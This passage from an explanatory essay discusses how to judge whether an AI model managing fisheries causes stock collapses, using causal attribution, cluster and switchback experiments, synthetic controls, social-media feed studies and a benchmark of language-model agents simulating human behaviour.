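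However, people who have lost their fish need to know whether the model is responsible for what happened in their own lake, and an average over simulated runs cannot show that. An average can also hide one grossly careless decision made under a policy that usually works. Scientists, environmentalists and Democratic lawmakers in the United States already use event attribution to argue that fossil fuel companies made particular disasters worse. According to SEEC's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026), the companies and their Republican allies are contesting the implications.

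Hannart and colleagues argue that a single factor can cause an event even though every event has many causes. Denying this would require a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which they consider far too strict. They add that saying emissions only made an event more likely can be too cautious when the evidence shows that it probably would not have happened without them. The same applies to the overseer. If further runs confirm the present rates, the evaluator can say that the model probably caused a given collapse, meaning that the stock would probably have survived under the fixed quota.

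That standard could support compensation, but it can be a poor guide to how much the company should pay. Suppose the model manages 100 lakes, half of them in drought, and 60 stocks collapse. The fixed quota would have saved between 40 and 50 of those stocks, but if the company must pay whenever the model was probably responsible, it would compensate all 60 owners in full. If the risk under the quota were 40% rather than 20%, the attributable fraction would be 0.33. The company might then pay nobody under the same rule, although the model would have caused at least 20 collapses.

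The company could instead pay each owner the attributable fraction of their loss. If monotonicity holds and the losses are equal in size, the total would match the harm the model did, and nobody would have to decide which stocks it destroyed. Some owners would still receive money for a collapse that would have happened anyway, and others would receive too little for a collapse that would not have happened without the model.

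## Real populations that cannot be rerun

Every method so far requires running the lake again. Suppose the company now puts the model in charge of a real lake with 20 human fishers, and the stock collapses three years later. Nobody can restore the lake to its earlier state or repeat the same weather and breeding under a fixed quota, so the evaluator has no matched runs. Comparing the years before and after the model took over is a poor substitute, because the climate, the price of fuel or the demand for fish may have changed at the same time.

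The standard way to measure a treatment's effect in a changing world is a randomised experiment. Researchers treat a random part of a population and compare it with the rest, who live through the same changes. But this comparison is fair only if treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* calls such effects interference, or spillover.

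### How randomising individuals can miss a collapse

Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns ten of the fishers to the model's quotas and the other ten to the prudent fixed quota, all on the same lake. The model's quotas are so loose that the stock collapses, and all 20 fishers end up with nothing to catch. The experiment finds no difference between the groups, although the model destroyed the fishery. The ten fishers under the model may look better off, because they caught more before the fish ran out. A larger lake with 2,000 fishers would only make the same misleading result more precise.

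Interference can also make an effect look too large. If a website lowers the price of some holiday rentals, those rentals may take bookings from the others, and comparing the two groups then counts each of these bookings twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, tested this at Airbnb by randomising rentals individually in one experiment and in clusters in another. They estimate that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found by individual randomisation.

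Vaccine researchers have the same problem, because a vaccinated person may also protect unvaccinated neighbours. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, describes a population A, where some people get a vaccine, and a population B, where nobody does:

- The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in A with people in B.
- The total effect compares vaccinated people in A with people in B.
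- The overall effect compares everyone in A with everyone in B.

An overseer's evaluator needs the overall effect, which requires several populations with the overseer and several without it.

### Randomising communities or alternating policies

The most direct solution is to randomise whole communities. The evaluator randomly assigns some lakes to the model and the rest to the fixed quota, then compares how many stocks collapse under each. Each lake is only one observation, so at the simulated collapse rates of 60% and 20%, the evaluator would need about 23 lakes per policy, and the trial would take years.

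This design assumes partial interference, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* defines as contact within groups but not between them. Under that assumption, researchers can also measure how effects spread within a group. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned villages to different levels of treatment, then randomly chose which households in each village to treat. This let the researchers separate the direct effect on treated households from the spillover to their untreated neighbours.

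The assumption fails if fishers move between lakes. When the model closes one lake, boats from that lake may move to one with the fixed quota and deplete it, which makes the model look better than it is. Lingering effects are less of a problem because each lake keeps the same policy throughout, but the trial has to last long enough for slow damage to appear.

With only one lake, the evaluator can run a switchback experiment, which alternates the policies over time. They divide the trial into blocks of equal length, pick a policy for each block at random and compare the average outcomes. Everyone on the lake has the same policy at any moment, so no one using one policy competes for fish with someone using the other. But the effects of one block can carry over into the next.

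*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with two ways of assigning drivers. One always sends the nearest driver, and the other keeps drivers where future demand is likely. Just after a switch to the first method, drivers are still well placed from the second, so the first performs unusually well. After a switch back, drivers are badly placed, so the second method starts poorly. A comparison that ignores this can severely underestimate the benefit of the second method.

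In Hu and Wager's model, the influence of a decision fades exponentially. After a time *t*, at most e^(−*t*/*m*) of it remains, where a larger *m* means slower fading. If *m* is one month, at most 5% remains after three months, so the evaluator can discard the first three months of each block as a burn-in period. With burn-in, halving the error takes an experiment little more than four times as long, compared with about eight times as long without it. Switching less often also reduces the bias from carryover, as Xiong and Chin (2024) show in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, but it makes the estimate noisier. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of such experiments to find out how long carryover lasts.

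Catches have lasting effects on a fish stock. If the model empties the lake in one block, the fixed quota is then tested on an empty lake, and part of the damage is attributed to it. Hu and Wager's assumption excludes effects that accumulate or persist, so alternation suits an overseer whose decisions wear off quickly, such as one that shares out each day's jobs, but not one that sets fishing quotas.

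### Staggered introduction and synthetic control

In a staggered introduction, every lake eventually gets the model, but in random order. At each date, the evaluator compares the lakes that have it with those still waiting. Halloran describes such a trial during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. For each confirmed case, researchers listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly decided whether to vaccinate the eligible adults in this group immediately or after 21 days. From the tenth day on, nobody vaccinated in the immediate groups fell ill with Ebola, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups.

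Three weeks was long enough because both the disease and the vaccine act quickly. But if the model's quotas take three years to ruin a lake and every lake is using the model after one year, the comparison ends before the harm appears. The rollout can also affect lakes that are still waiting for the model. Fishers there might catch as much as possible before the new quotas start, which would make the model look good by comparison.

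Sometimes the company has already put the model in charge of one lake without randomising. The evaluator can then build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other lakes' fish stocks that closely tracked this lake's stock before the change. Suppose this lake's stock matched 60% of Lake North's plus 40% of Lake South's for the ten years before the model took over. Three years after the change, the stock is at 25% of its unfished size and the weighted average is at 50%, so the estimated effect is −25 percentage points.

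To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each untouched lake, as if the model had taken charge there. If there are 19 untouched lakes and the lake the model managed has the largest gap of all 20, the *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

An evaluator who uses a synthetic control assumes that the lake would have continued to match it without the model. A fish disease in this lake alone would break the match, and the evaluator could mistake its effect for the model's. The result would also be biased if boats left the lake for Lake North, or if the stock at Lake South were still recovering from damage done by an earlier overseer.

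### Feed algorithms as a policy for a whole society

The algorithm that chooses which posts people see on social media is the nearest existing case of one automated policy acting on a whole society. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out that changing this algorithm also changes how people interact with one another.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content. But the researchers found no significant change in their political knowledge, issue polarisation or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

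That result concerns changing the feed for only some users. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the participants still saw posts from friends who had the algorithmic feed. In the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, Munger criticises such experiments for looking only at individual users, where large effects are unlikely. If the algorithm had made the whole country more polarised, both groups would have become more polarised, and the difference between them could still have been zero.

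The algorithm also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, applied throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed, the share under the normal algorithm would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. The true figure could be closer to 40.9%, because the changes were in place for only part of the study.

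Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison remained fair because it covered the same weeks for both groups. But readers could not know that the algorithm in the study differed from the usual one. Anyone who evaluates a real overseer therefore needs a dated record of every change to the model and its instructions.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among users who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching it off had no detectable effect on users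 who already had it. Neither change altered affective polarisation.

The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was removed, which helps explain the asymmetry. Users had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured differences between the two groups may also have contributed. If an overseer removes an algorithm and sees no change, that does not prove the algorithm had no effect, because the population may already have adapted to it.

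Other experiments changed the ranking itself. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts with hostile or antidemocratic political content up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. After a week, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

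*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own over six months among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between users' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The result was significant at the 0.05 level, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so it might not remain significant after a correction for all ten.

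Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect a larger effect, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and writers might adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested it at that scale. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) captured some of this feedback in controlled experiments whose rankings changed as people responded. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation compared with a neutral ranking, though the experiments were much simpler than a real platform.

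### Whether a result from simulation holds for people

Experiments on real societies are difficult, so companies may prefer to judge an overseer on simulated citizens. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested how well 12 language models reproduce the results of well-known experiments on people.

In one of these, the public-goods game, four players each get 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and less over time.

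| Behaviour | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the first round | About 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution in the tenth round | About 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Average offer when the other player can reject the split | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Share of a group needed to overturn a convention | 21–25% | 0 of 7 |

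In seven of the 11 models, contributions rose between the first and last rounds, and they fell clearly in only one. A simple formula that made each agent contribute more when the others did came closer to human behavior, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. The models were also sensitive to prompts. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points.

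The most important result for overseers is that letting players punish each other lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to 53% of the points available. In this version of the game, players could give up one point to take three from another player, an option that raises contributions in human groups. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that used the most points on punishment. Some models contributed close to the maximum even without punishment, which may explain why punishment did not raise contributions, but this does not explain the decreases.

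All the models were small open-weight ones that could run on a single consumer graphics card, so the best current models may behave differently. The human figures come mostly from Western university participants, and the punishment figure comes from a single experiment. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that simulated citizens can respond in the wrong direction than it is of how often they do.

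Suppose one overseer fines fishers who exceed their quota and another only asks them to stop. If fines provoke the simulated fishers to catch more, more lakes will collapse under the first overseer, and the evaluator can correctly attribute the extra collapses to its policy. Yet the same fines might have saved a lake with human fishers, so the overseer's effect can reverse when people replace the simulated fishers.

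The error can also make a bad overseer look good. Simulated fishers who become more cooperative on their own may keep the stock healthy under an overseer that does nothing, even though human fishers under the same overseer might cooperate less each year until the stock collapses. A short simulation would be especially misleading, because the simulated citizens resembled people most closely at the start.

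Before the main test, an evaluator can repeat a human experiment with a known result, using the agents that will play the citizens. If punishment makes people cooperate more but makes these agents cooperate less, the simulation is unsuitable for judging an overseer that uses fines. If the agents respond as people did, the next step is to try the overseer on a few real lakes, where a human manager can close the fishery before the stock falls too far.
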